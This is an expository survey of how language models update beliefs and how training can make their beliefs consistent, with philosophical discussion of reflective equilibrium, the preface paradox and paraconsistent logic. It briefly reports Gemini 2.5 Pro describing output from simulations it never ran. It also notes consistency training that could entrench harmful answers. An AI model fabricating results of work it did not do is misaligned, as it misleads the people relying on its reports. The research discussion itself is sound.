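The closest thing to data in this method is what John Rawls called considered judgements. People make them when they are well informed, are calm enough to think, and do not stand to gain from the answer. Rawls proposed discarding judgements that people make hesitantly. Joseph Raz objected that doubt about a judgement is no reason to exclude it from the start, since a weak judgement will probably be rejected during the process anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone with far-right commitments who feels a slight pull towards equality. If they discarded that hesitant judgement, they would lose something that might have corrected their other judgements.

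Some philosophers would also exclude judgements that are unjustified or rest on factual mistakes. Most defenders of the method reply that its purpose is to decide which judgements are justified. Defenders disagree about how much weight a person's initial commitments deserve. Elgin gives them a weak presumption in their favour, partly because they tie the result to something outside the system, which is also a response to the isolation objection. Michael DePaul allows for moral conversion, in which someone abandons most of their initial beliefs. In the formal model, this disagreement is largely about the size of α_F.

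It is also unclear what moral judgements are evidence of. A thermometer reading is evidence about the temperature because the temperature affects it. A person's judgement that fishing is fine may depend more on growing up among anglers than on whether fishing is fine. The worry is greater for a language model, whose moral opinions come from other people's text and from raters' preferences. A theory that fitted those opinions perfectly might only summarise what people tend to say.

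One possible reply is that the origin of a belief does not matter. Lohse (2023), in *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies*, treats reflective equilibrium as a test that a belief passes if careful adjustment *could* have produced it, however it arose. An opinion that a model picked up from angling magazines could therefore pass. But the adjustment must start from some judgements, so the reply only helps someone who already trusts them.

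Norman Daniels added a rule against counting the same judgement twice. A judgement that directly supports a moral principle should not also support the background theory used to argue for that principle. Breaking this rule is like using 20 coin tosses to choose a bias of 70 per cent and then citing the same tosses as a successful test of it.

Even careful reasoners may end up with different answers. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) simulated communities in which every member was guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, and found it surprisingly difficult to get a community to settle on a small number of equilibria. Two models could therefore both follow the method and still disagree, for example about fishing.

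### How models respond to evidence

Updating beliefs by Bayes' rule requires coherent probabilities. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) asked GPT-5 to answer as 553 people who had judged each candidate's chances in several states before the 2020 US presidential election. The model's probabilities for an event and its negation almost always added up to 1. It sometimes judged two events together to be more probable than one of them alone but, unlike some of the people, never more probable than each of them. GPT-5 had presumably learned who won those states, so the result may not carry over to questions whose answers it doesn't know.

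In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues showed models sequences of tosses from biased coins. The models often started with a wrong estimate of the probability of heads, but then updated it broadly as Bayes' rule requires. Most of the remaining error came from the starting estimate. The tosses affected the models' estimates more than explicit statements in the prompt about the coin's bias did. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025), larger pretrained models followed the rule more closely, with a correlation of 0.906 between consistency and the logarithm of model size. Updating seems to be harder in long interactions. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models in strategic games updated roughly as they should at first, then got worse as the games went on.

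Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways for a model to take evidence into account and measured how far each departed from exact Bayesian updating. Some were nearly exact. Others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb, and these often did better on the tasks.

A model with wrong estimates can get closer to the truth by breaking Bayes' rule than by following it. Suppose a model estimates that 10 per cent of patients have an infection, and that a test is positive for 90 per cent of those who have it and 1 per cent of those who don't. After a positive test, Bayes' rule gives a probability of infection of 0.09/(0.09 + 0.009), or 91 per cent. But if the test is actually positive for 60 per cent of infected patients and 20 per cent of the others, the correct probability is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.18), or 25 per cent. A model that ignored the rule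 and answered "about 50 per cent" would contradict its own estimates but be much closer to the correct figure.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic assumptions about the world are wrong. Alternatively, the figures a model states may leave out information, some of which it uses when answering directly. In either case, forcing a model to update exactly could make its answers worse unless the figures also improve.

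### Testing and discarding hypotheses

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested models on tasks closer to scientific work. In its version of Twenty Questions, the model proposes animals that fit the answers so far and chooses the next yes-or-no question. In ProteinWorld, a set of invented worlds, the model chooses from six experiments to identify which of eight classes a protein belongs to. The prompt states each class's starting probability and how the results depend on the class. After each result, the model gives a new probability for every class. The researchers compared these probabilities with the exact Bayesian answer, using a measure that heavily penalises a model for discarding a hypothesis too early.

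Good probabilities also help a model choose the next experiment. If eight classes are equally likely, a test that divides them four against four gives 1 bit of information, while a test for one particular class gives about 0.54 bits on average. A model that has wrongly ruled out some classes may fail to identify the more informative test. Reasoning helps with this choice, but *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) found that it did not completely close the gap between models and people in choosing what evidence to collect.

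Without step-by-step reasoning, all five models that Filbry's group tested ended up giving the true answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower, on average, than a program that followed Bayes' rule exactly. The newer models often identified the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B, an openly available model from Google, matched the program on the simpler protein worlds, and its updates in Twenty Questions were mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

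In harder protein worlds, no formula gives the answer, so the model needs to run a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this without a hint. When it couldn't run code, it reported output from simulations it had never run. With access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the exact program's performance.

These are impressive results for calculating with known probabilities, but a scientist usually has to estimate the probabilities too. ProteinWorld supplies them. In Twenty Questions, the researchers took them from the model's own judgements about what the answer would be for each animal, so the comparison tests whether the model combines its judgements properly but does little to test whether they are true. Both tests would mostly miss the problem that Chen's group identified.

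Developers are building "AI scientists", systems that generate hypotheses, run experiments and write up the results. Filbry and colleagues report that these systems usually rank hypotheses by rules of thumb or experimental scores and do not track the probabilities of rival hypotheses. As a result, a system could overreact to one strange result or abandon a good hypothesis too soon. They recommend that the model update its beliefs itself, using reasoning and code, while the system keeps an explicit record of the current beliefs.

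The record would let people inspect those beliefs and would carry them from one conversation to the next, where models are less consistent. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for related forecasts in a single chat, the answers broke a law of probability in about 10 per cent of cases. Across separate chats, violations occurred more than half the time for most combinations of model and law. This fits Goldstein's view that models can be coherent within a conversation without being coherent between conversations.

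### Learning from a teacher that guesses

Training can also improve updating. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) had models recommend flights to simulated users whose preferences about price, duration and other features were hidden. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the user wanted. A program that applied Bayes' rule exactly improved from 58 per cent accuracy after the first round to 81 per cent after the fifth. Three small models stayed at 36 to 38 per cent, hardly better than guessing, and people reached 47 per cent.

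The researchers then trained the small models on examples of good recommendations. Some examples came from an "oracle" that always picked the flight the user wanted, and others came from the Bayesian program, which often picked the wrong flight in the early rounds.

| Accuracy after the fifth round | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
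| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The program's guesses probably taught more than the correct answers because they depended only on what the assistant had seen. Nobody could be certain of the user's preferences after one round, so a correct answer at that stage contains information the model cannot infer. Qiu and colleagues had expected copying the program's best guesses to teach a model to stay uncertain for longer. The training also helped with hotel recommendations and with shopping for real products, a task too complicated for the exact program. These models are small and old, and it is unclear how much the training would help a current model that can already work out the right probabilities by reasoning.

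### Stating the rule and following it

A model could make the same choices as a Bayesian program without having any probabilities about the user. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) looked for such probabilities inside the flight models in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. In their tests, Gemma agreed with the exact Bayesian program's choice 84 per cent of the time after training on Bayesian guesses and 69 per cent after training on correct answers. Probes could recover beliefs about the user's preferences from the middle layers of both versions, but did so more accurately in the one trained on Bayesian guesses.

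The two versions of Gemma also differed in how they used those beliefs. The version trained on guesses chose about as well as its internal beliefs allowed, while the version trained on correct answers held information that it failed to use. Copying beliefs from the first version into the second improved the second version's choices, but they remained worse than the first's. Other interventions only partly changed the first version's choices, so the evidence that it computes Bayes' rule is incomplete.

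In *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (2024), models could choose the correct probability in a multiple-choice question without using it to predict what would happen next. A model might give each side of a die a one in six chance, then strongly favour one number when continuing a story in which someone rolls it. This isn't necessarily a mistake for a text predictor, since writers don't pick numbers at random, but it would be for an assistant that had to plan around the roll. Gemini's imaginary simulations are a more serious example, because the model described the right method and then falsely claimed to have used it.

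*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that a decision maker may sincerely hold, and act on, probabilities that break the axioms of probability. A model whose choices follow from its stated beliefs can therefore still be incoherent, so the beliefs themselves need checking too.

Models sometimes follow Bayes' rule themselves but condemn a person who does the same. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeated an earlier experiment on people, asking models to judge either a man or a woman in a scenario about a pilot. GPT-4o and Claude revised their probabilities roughly as Bayes' rule requires. But when the researchers described someone else who had made a similar Bayesian judgement, Claude gave that person the lowest possible rating for fairness every time. Most of the models' final probabilities were 95 per cent or higher, so the experiment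 was not a demanding test of updating. The two responses also don't strictly contradict each other, since an inference can be accurate and still be unfair to the person it concerns. A model with a worked-out view of fairness could explain when that is so, and whether the same criticism applies to its own answer.

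## Can training make a model's beliefs more consistent?

A solver doesn't change the model, so it has to repair the model's answers for every new set of questions. Training could change the weights so that the answers agree without repair, even when people ask related questions in separate conversations. Ordinary training does little to make answers agree, because it mostly scores them one at a time. *Position* (2026) proposes also scoring the relation between answers, for example by whether one contradicts the other.

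A model can score well on consistency if its mistakes agree with each other, or if it affirms so few claims that none conflict. Consistency scores therefore mean little unless we also measure how many claims the model affirms and how many of those are true.

### Training on its own conclusions

Betz and Richardson had trained 120 small models on the texts of simulated authors, whose majority opinions were often inconsistent. They then put each model through 600 steps of "self-training", in which it learned from texts it had written itself.

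1. The researchers made 200 prompts from comparisons that the model strongly believed, such as "player 2 is taller than player 1".
2. The model wrote five texts in response to each prompt.
3. A program discarded badly formed sentences and kept only texts that the model had scored as highly probable.
4. The program hid the relation ("taller" or "shorter") in each remaining sentence, and the model trained on filling the gap with the word it had written.

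This procedure works without checking for contradictions because the training texts contained many short arguments, from which the models had learned to argue as well as to repeat opinions. Suppose a model has a high degree of belief that Ann is taller than Bea and that Bea is taller than Cat, but a degree of belief of only 0.3 that Ann is taller than Cat. If it writes the first two claims, it will tend to write the third next, because arguments in the training texts follow that pattern. Training on the third claim then raises the model's degree of belief in it. Betz and Richardson confirmed that the models sometimes wrote sentences they disbelieved, and that far more of the models' sentences followed from earlier ones than contradicted them.

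In societies of 15 authors who disagreed a lot and left many consequences unstated, violations of the transitivity rule for heights fell from about 15 per cent to under 4 per cent. Further training on the original texts brought no comparable improvement, so the gain came from what the models wrote, not just from more training. Most of the change happened early, and the beliefs then stabilised. Models that began with less consistent beliefs moved further from their starting views.

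The models became consistent without giving up their opinions. Overconfident models at first moved sharply towards 0.5, but their degrees of belief then became more definite again while violations kept falling. The experiment could not test whether the beliefs became more accurate, because the players had no true heights. A model that settled on a consistent but completely wrong ranking would have counted as a success.

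### Learning a fact that contradicts old beliefs

In their 2023 paper, Betz and Richardson repeated the self-training with 60 new sets of texts and found that it also made the models' degrees of belief follow the laws of probability more closely. The order of the premises had less effect, and the degrees of belief came closer to satisfying the multiplication rule.

They then gave each model a new fact that contradicted something all its authors had agreed on. For example, if every author thought Ann was taller than Bea, the new fact might be that Bea was taller than Ann. Accepting it could require changing many other beliefs, depending on how many players the authors had placed between the two. In one version, the researchers included the new fact in a fifth of the prompts and continued the self-training. The models came to believe it fully, and their other beliefs moved towards what Bayes'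 rule required, with little overall loss of consistency. The fit was loose, however, and the researchers call the models "at most, noisy Bayesian agents".

When a model was trained on its own earlier beliefs together with the new fact, but without self-training, the measures of transitivity violation more than quadrupled and the degrees of belief collapsed towards 0.5. Training on the new fact alone also made the beliefs inconsistent. So a model that memorises a correction without working out what it implies may end up with less consistent beliefs than before.

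All these results come from small models and a very simple artificial language. Self-training requires a model that can already argue well, as current models can. But human-written text also contains bad arguments, and a model that had learned them would train itself on their conclusions too.

### Deductive closure training

*Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar idea to ordinary English, using Llama 2 7B. The method starts with a "seed" statement from a trusted source or from the model itself. The model writes further statements that the seed implies or contradicts, and estimates the probability that each one is true. A program then finds the most probable set of true and false labels that is consistent with those relations, and the model trains on the result.

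Suppose the seed is "Emperor Meiji was the last Japanese emperor", and the model gives it a probability of 0.6. It also writes an implication, "Japan has had no emperor since Meiji" (0.1), and a contradictory claim, "Meiji's son became emperor" (0.9). If the seed is true, the implication must be true and the contradictory claim false, which gives

0.6 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.006.

If the seed is false, the other two can take their more probable values, which gives

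0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.324.

The method therefore rejects the seed, even though the model gave it a probability above 50%. This choice between repairs follows the product rule. The check compares each new statement only with the seed, so two new statements that contradict each other could both enter the training data.

The researchers had the model generate roughly a hundred seed claims, and tested it on CREAK, a collection of true and false claims about well-known people and things. Accuracy rose from 71.7 per cent to 83.5 per cent without any outside information. When they trained the model on everything it had generated, instead of selecting a consistent set, accuracy reached only 77.5 per cent, so the selection helped. But training on just the seeds to which the model assigned the highest probability gave 80.0 per cent, which was not significantly worse than the best version. Much of the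 improvement may therefore have come from practice at judging claims rather than from logic.

A second test used 250 pairs of similar claims, one true and one false, such as "Zendaya was raised in the US" and "Zendaya was raised in Scotland". Akyürek and colleagues report how often the model called both claims true and how often it judged both correctly. Readers can calculate how often it called both false from these figures and the overall accuracy.

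| Training | Both called true | Both called false | Both judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 18.4% | 36.8% |
| Seeds only | 20.4% | 28.8% | 47.6% |
| Seeds and contradictions | 12.0% | 36.8% | 47.6% |
| Seeds, implications and contradictions | 19.2% | 27.6% | 49.6% |

Adding contradictions to the seeds reduced the share of pairs in which the model called both claims true from 20.4 to 12.0 per cent, but it did not increase the share that the model judged correctly. The share in which it called both false rose by 8 points, which accounts for nearly all of the reduction. The model had become more consistent mainly by rejecting more claims. This version would have scored best on a test that counted only contradictions.

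The method did more to help the model accept the consequences of new information. When the researchers trained Llama 2 on ten invented changes to known facts, it answered 0.7 per cent of the questions about their consequences correctly. Training it on consequences it had worked out itself, with the help of related facts, raised this to 41.7 per cent. With a thousand changes at once, the best result was 15.4 per cent, compared with 4.1 per cent for ordinary training.

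Deductive closure training also weakened the reversal curse. After ordinary training on sentences that name a celebrity's parent, the model could name the child when given the parent 2.2 per cent of the time, compared with 48.3 per cent after deductive closure training. This was probably because the generated text included some facts in the other order. The improvement was much smaller for descriptions such as "the ninth Chancellor of Germany".

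A model can become more accurate by learning from itself. Akyürek and colleagues prove that a simplified version of the method must help with a new question if the model's answers to related seed questions are usually right and seeing a correct one makes the model sufficiently more likely to answer the new question correctly. If the seed answers are right 80 per cent of the time and the model would normally get the new question right half the time, a correct related answer has to raise its chance of success above 62.5 per cent, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. There is no such guarantee on subjects where the model is usually wrong, and the training could spread its errors.

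### Penalising broken rules

Another approach is to write the logical rules into the training objective. *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2025) does this with a system called LoCo-LM. The model answers questions about the claims in each rule, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that its answers satisfy the rule.

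For example, one rule is that if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal. If the model gives 0.9 to "a daffodil is a flower" and 0.3 to "a daffodil is mortal", and the two answers are independent, the probability of breaking the rule is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The probability of satisfying it is 0.37, so the penalty is −ln(0.37), or about 0.99. Raising the second probability to 0.9 would reduce the penalty to 0.09. But lowering the first to 0.1 would reduce it to 0.07, so the model could get a slightly lower penalty by denying that daffodils are flowers. To prevent this, the researchers used a version of the rule that also requires the model to give the known answer about the flower.

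The LoCo-LM experiments used facts and rules from BeliefBank, a collection about animals and plants that an earlier group had built to test a solver. The language model Macaw was trained on facts about seven of these animals and plants and tested on 85. LoCo-LM training raised its F1 score from 81 to 96 per cent and its consistency with "if … then" rules from 83 to 99 per cent. ConCoRD, which uses a solver, reached 91 per cent on both measures. Ordinary training on the same facts reduced the F1 score to 3 per cent, because most of the facts were negative, such as "a daffodil is not a vertebrate", and the model learned to answer "false" to almost everything. Its consistency score was still 72 per cent, because a rule counts as broken only if the model accepts the "if" part, which it rarely did.

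The advantage over ordinary training disappeared when there was plenty of data. When trained on three quarters of the available facts, including the rules' conclusions, a model without the logical penalty was as consistent as one with it and slightly more accurate.

Calanzone and colleagues also trained Llama 2 7B on different kinds of rules. A negation rule requires the model to accept either a claim or its negation, but not both.

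| Rules used in training | F1 on facts | Consistent with "if … then" rules | Consistent on negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 45% | 34% |
| Negation only | 22% | 14% | 48% |
| "If … then" only | 98% | 99% | 1% |
| Both | 75% | 76% | 82% |

When trained only on "if … then" rules, the model became almost perfect on facts and implications but gave nearly every claim the same answer as its negation. A test of implications alone would have missed this failure. Training on both kinds of rule gave a more balanced result. That model was more consistent on average than Llama 2 70B, which is ten times larger, but it did worse on facts and implications than the model trained on implications alone. It isn't clear how well the method would work for the many kinds of logical relation in a worldview.

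Some of the improvement carried over to other facts. After training on properties of six broad categories, such as dogs and boats, Llama 2's F1 score on 432 narrower ones rose from 21 to 72 per cent. Its consistency with "if … then" rules rose from 63 to 80 per cent, but its consistency with the same rules in reverse ("if it is not mortal, it is not a flower") fell from 84 to 59 per cent. Models trained on BeliefBank's "if … then" rules were also more consistent on unseen chains of scientific explanation. The researchers think the transfer within BeliefBank depends on similarity between the training and test facts. Training a model on facts about albatrosses may therefore improve its answers about cockerels, but this is little evidence that it would also make the model consistent on an unrelated subject such as taxation.

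LoCo-LM also depends on having correct rules to train on. Adding a disputed rule such as P→W to the training objective would settle part of the fishing argument in advance.

### Labels that predict each other

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to do without both rules about the subject and human answers. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), takes a list of claims and searches for a set of "true" and "false" labels that fit together. The score for a set of labels D is

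U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D).

To calculate P(D), the method hides each label in turn, uses a pretrained model to estimate its probability given all the others, and adds up the logarithms. I(D) is the number of contradictions between pairs of labels, and α sets the balance between P(D) and I(D). Without I(D), the model could score well by labeling everything true, since each label would then be easy to predict from the rest. The method checks only for very simple contradictions, such as labeling two different answers to the same sum as correct.

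The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It then repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label the model rates most probable given the others, and fixes any contradictions this causes. The search keeps the new labels if they improve the score. It sometimes keeps them even when they lower the score, which helps it escape a poor early guess, but the probability of this falls as the search goes on. Finally, the model trains on the resulting labels.

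With Llama 3 models, this worked as well as training on the correct answers for judging solutions to maths problems and recognising common misconceptions. It worked better than training on labels from ordinary human raters for judging which of two responses was more helpful and harmless. Its accuracy at guessing which of two blog posts a man had written was 80 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for people. Wen and colleagues thought the results were too good to be true, so one of them repeated the work independently with different code.

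They also tested ICM on a frontier model of 2025. They used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses, trained a reward model on the labels, and used the reward model to train an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. The assistant scored about as well on average as one trained with Anthropic's high-quality human labels, but it did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. In its post about the method, Anthropic describes a similar success with an assistant based on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku.

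These experiments show that coherence can be a useful training signal for a large, modern model, but they don't show that the resulting assistant contradicts itself less. ICM makes a set of labels for one task coherent, and the researchers scored the assistant on response quality. Nobody seems to have published evidence that self-training, deductive closure training or LoCo-LM makes a frontier model's beliefs more consistent. Such evidence would also have to show more consistency than current models achieve by reasoning for longer before answering.

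### Coherent labels for the wrong thing

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains ICM's success in terms of description length. The most coherent labels are those with the shortest description in a code based on the pretrained model. Because that model has learned from an enormous amount of text, patterns it can describe briefly are more likely to be real. The explanation also suggests that the method will fail when the model can describe some other pattern more briefly than the truth.

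Wen and colleagues themselves showed a case where ICM fails. They pretended to like only poems that mention the sun and used ICM to judge which of two poems was better. It did no better than guessing, because nothing about the phrase "better poem" suggests the sun.

In that case, the method found nothing useful, but it could also find a clear pattern that is the wrong one. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested this with political claims labelled for both accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked about accuracy, most methods still sorted the claims by political leaning, because it was more noticeable to the model. The methods also did worse on maths problems when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions.

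Contrast-consistent search, one of the methods tested, shows why consistency can't guarantee that a method finds the truth. It trains a probe on a model's activations to give confident, opposite verdicts on a claim and its negation. A probe for truth would do this, but so would a probe for what the character in the prompt believes, since someone who accepts a claim normally rejects its negation. Earlier research had found that the search could pick out the character's opinion instead of the truth.

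None of the methods was reliable on any of Canavan and colleagues' three challenges. One challenge mixed maths problems with political value judgements, on which the methods should have expressed less confidence. Combining several predictors, or adding some training on easy questions with known answers, only partly helped. The researchers used versions of Llama 3.1 and replaced ICM with a method that needs less computation and repeatedly relabels examples using its previous labels. They cite *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, as finding that its labels are about as accurate as ICM's. If so, ICM may be unreliable on these challenges too, and its search for contradictions may contribute less to its results than its name suggests.

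The problem is harder to detect where there are no agreed answers. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei apply ICM to moral judgements in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. Labels that all reflect one political outlook would fit together well, and there would be no answer key to show that the method had found that outlook instead of moral truth.

### Training for the same answer every time

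Since 2025, researchers have used the name "consistency training" for a broader group of methods. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) defines it as any training that encourages a model to respond similarly to related inputs without telling it what the right response is. In symbols, the training minimises the average of

d(f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂)),

where x is a prompt, τ₁ and τ₂ are two ways of presenting it, f is the model's output or internal activity, and d measures the difference.

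Most of this work is about framing rather than logic. A model might answer a question correctly but change its answer when the user says which answer they prefer, or refuse a harmful request but comply when it is part of a story. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) compares methods that make the model's words, activations or attention patterns the same with and without the user's preference or the story. This could help a model keep its view when a user rewords a question, but it would not resolve a conflict between different claims, such as P, P→W and ¬W.

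The formula is zero for any response that never changes, whether it is right or wrong. If a model gives a harmful answer to most versions of a question and a good answer to a few, the easiest way to make its answers agree may be to remove the good ones. The title of *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* refers to this danger. Researchers can reduce it by choosing one version, usually the plain question, as the standard that the others should match, but then the result is only as good as the model's answer to that version.

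*Self-CTRL* (2026) trains a model so that what it says about its own behaviour predicts what it does. In one example, the model states a rule that implies it will refuse a request, then complies. The training can remove the conflict by making the model refuse or by relaxing the rule. Both outcomes are equally consistent and make the model easier to predict, but only refusal helps if the request is harmful.

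The same choice comes up for ordinary facts. The survey *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale (2025)* describes REPAIR, a method that fits a single ranking to a model's conflicting comparisons and then trains the model on comparisons that follow from the ranking. XLM-RoBERTa's answers put Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris, and Paris north of Warsaw. Reversing any one answer gives a consistent order, but all three of the resulting orders are wrong. Berlin is slightly north of Warsaw, and both are north of Paris, so two of the three answers need to change. A method that changed as few answers as possible would therefore train the model on a wrong order.

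A better method would protect some beliefs more than others. *VAL-Bench* (2025) suggests that training could in principle follow the AGM theory of belief revision, using the pretraining text to determine how firmly the model should hold each belief. For example, nearly everyone who writes about vaccines might say that they are good for society, while writers disagree more about whether technology is good in itself, so a model that had to give up one of these claims would give up the second. Researchers can't yet build this directly because they have no operation that detects contradiction or implication in a network's internal representations. The method would also give the most protection to the claims people repeat most often, including popular misconceptions.

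## Must a good worldview be fully consistent?

Solvers and consistency training both treat a contradiction as something to remove. Hofweber and colleagues describe the norm behind this, which is that rationality requires a set of beliefs to contain no contradictions. Under this norm, a believer whose set contains any must revise it, even if the norm provides no method for doing so. Several philosophers and logicians think this asks too much of people. Their reasons apply at least as well to a language model, which makes claims about far more subjects than any one person does.

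### An author who expects mistakes

*The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes an author who believes every statement in their new book. Readers found errors in the author's earlier books, so the author also believes, and admits in the preface, that at least one statement in this one is false. Each of these beliefs is well supported, but they can't all be true. It is hard to see which one to give up, because dropping the admission would mean claiming to have written a book without a mistake, and the author doesn't know which statement is false.

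Makinson tentatively answered that each of the author's beliefs is rational but together they are not, so the author must change the set. Makinson did not explain how. Decades later, in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012), he accepted that inconsistent beliefs can be rational and looked for criteria for when someone may reasonably keep them. In *Logic of the Preface Paradox*, Jacquette argues that the author need not be inconsistent. In his version, the author says it is highly probable that everything in the book is true and also highly probable that the book contains errors. Jacquette proposes indexing the two claims so that they no longer conflict.

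Makinson's author doesn't need that device, because being confident of each statement is not the same as being confident of all of them. Suppose the book contains 1,000 independent statements, each with a probability of 99.9 per cent. The probability that all of them are true is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

so the book has a 63 per cent chance of containing an error. An author with a degree of belief of 0.999 in each statement and 0.63 in the preface breaks no law of probability. What fails is the rule that anyone who believes A and believes B may also believe "A and B". Makinson's later paper calls this rule "lossy". Joining 100 of the author's statements leaves a probability of about 90 per cent, and joining 693 leaves one no better than a coin toss. (The figures depend on independence. If the errors tended to occur together, the chance of a perfect book could be as high as 99.9 per cent.)

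This explains why the author is reasonable, but an assistant usually has to state its claims without giving their probabilities. A user who reasons from a thousand of its answers together will probably rely on at least one false premise, even if each answer was reasonable on its own.

Enforcing full consistency could make a worldview worse. Of the 1,001 claims in the example, the preface has the least support, so a weighted MaxSAT solver would remove it. Under the sum rule, the preface has a weight of 0.63 and every other claim has a weight of 0.999. Under the product rule, the weights are about 0.54 and 6.9. Under either rule, the author is left with consistent beliefs that imply the book is perfect, which has only a 37 per cent chance of being true.

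### Containing a contradiction

If the author keeps all 1,001 claims, any statement follows from them in classical logic. Paraconsistent logics prevent this. In the 1970s the logician Nuel Belnap designed one for computers that receive information from conflicting sources. It gives each claim one of four values: true, false, both or neither. "Both" means only that the computer has been told that the claim is true and also told that it is false.

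Suppose "fish feel pain" has the value "both" and "the Moon is made of cheese" is simply false. "Fish feel pain or the Moon is made of cheese" counts as true, because its first half is at least true. "Fish do not feel pain" also counts as true. But the Moon is not made of cheese, so we can no longer safely infer B from "A or B" and "not A". The classical derivation of any claim from a contradiction needs that step. Giving it up is a drawback, because people use it whenever they rule out one of two possibilities and conclude that the other is right. The philosopher Graham Priest goes further than Belnap's scheme requires and argues that some contradictions are true, such as those produced by "this sentence is false".

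In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) built a reasoner of Belnap's kind that uses a language model as its source. They ask the model separately whether it can verify a claim and whether it can refute it. If it can do both, they call the result a glut, and if it can do neither, a gap. In tests on 800 questions with proposed answers, six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produced gluts about 30 per cent of the time. Leaving out gluts and gaps raised the F1 score by about 6 points over ordinary true-or-false judgements. But the method gave a verdict on only a little over half of the questions, and some of the gain may have come from skipping hard questions.

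They also tested the reasoner on a small medical knowledge base with 28 rules about types of drug and 200 facts about particular drugs. Some of the rules were deliberately false, such as "benzodiazepines are not addictive". The reasoner derived 712 further claims and asked GPT-4o about each. It found 92 contradictions, or gluts, including one for each of the 25 opioids that the rules implied were not addictive. The contradictions did not spread, and the reasoner could still draw conclusions about other drugs.

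The logic more or less guarantees that the contradictions stay local, since it records the evidence for and against a claim separately. The more useful result is that the method found the planted errors. But it found them by comparing the rules with GPT-4o, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model can tolerate contradictions among its own beliefs. Containing an error is also a poor substitute for correcting it. Four kinds of mistake account for 62 of the 92 contradictions, and each kind probably comes from a single false rule. Deleting those four rules would remove most of the contradictions, and a patient who asked about Valium would get an answer instead of a report of conflicting evidence.

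### Beliefs that never meet

In "Logic for Equivocators" (1982), the philosopher David Lewis described once believing that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Any two of these beliefs could be true together, but not all three. Lewis suggested that his beliefs were divided into internally consistent fragments, and that different fragments guided him in different situations. Robert Stalnaker similarly argued that a person can be in several separate states of belief at once. The inconsistency doesn't lead to absurd conclusions because the person never reasons from all the fragments together. This works until a task, such as drawing a map of the town, requires beliefs from more than one fragment.

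The description seems to suit a language model that speaks as several personas, each with its own beliefs. But people may hold contradictory beliefs even without fragments. Sommer and Lombrozo, in *Do Whales Have Hair?*, asked 500 American adults sets of three related questions, such as "Do whales have hair?", "Are whales mammals?" and "Do all mammals have hair?" Inconsistent answers fell from 20.5 per cent among people who saw the questions in that order to 8 per cent among those who saw them in reverse, which brought the relevant facts to mind before the question about whales' hair. The researchers didn't count sets that included "I don't know" as inconsistent, which should have removed many guesses.

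Everyone then saw their three answers together and could change them. People who had contradicted themselves were much more likely to change an answer, and about 70 per cent of everyone who made changes moved towards consistency.

Inconsistent answers don't always come from inconsistent beliefs. Someone may say that all ducks lay eggs and that male ducks don't, because they took the first question to be about species of duck. Sommer and Lombrozo included questions like these for comparison in a second experiment with 274 people. For sets like the one about whales, 42 per cent of those who gave inconsistent answers blamed the answers themselves, compared with only 8 per cent for sets like the one about ducks. The rest mostly blamed how they had read the questions. The researchers estimate that at least 8 per cent of all participants held truly inconsistent beliefs, counting only people who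 contradicted themselves, wanted to revise their answers and blamed the answers themselves. That is a low estimate for one set of questions, so nearly everyone must hold some inconsistent beliefs across a whole worldview.

Sommer and Lombrozo think that inconsistency is normal and that consistency needs explaining. Nobody can check all their beliefs against each other, so people correct only the conflicts among beliefs that come to mind together. Sommer and Lombrozo doubt that fragments add much to this explanation. If fragments correspond to topics, beliefs about whales and mammals should belong to the same fragment, and the conflict between them would not have survived. If every sentence is its own fragment, the theory no longer explains anything.

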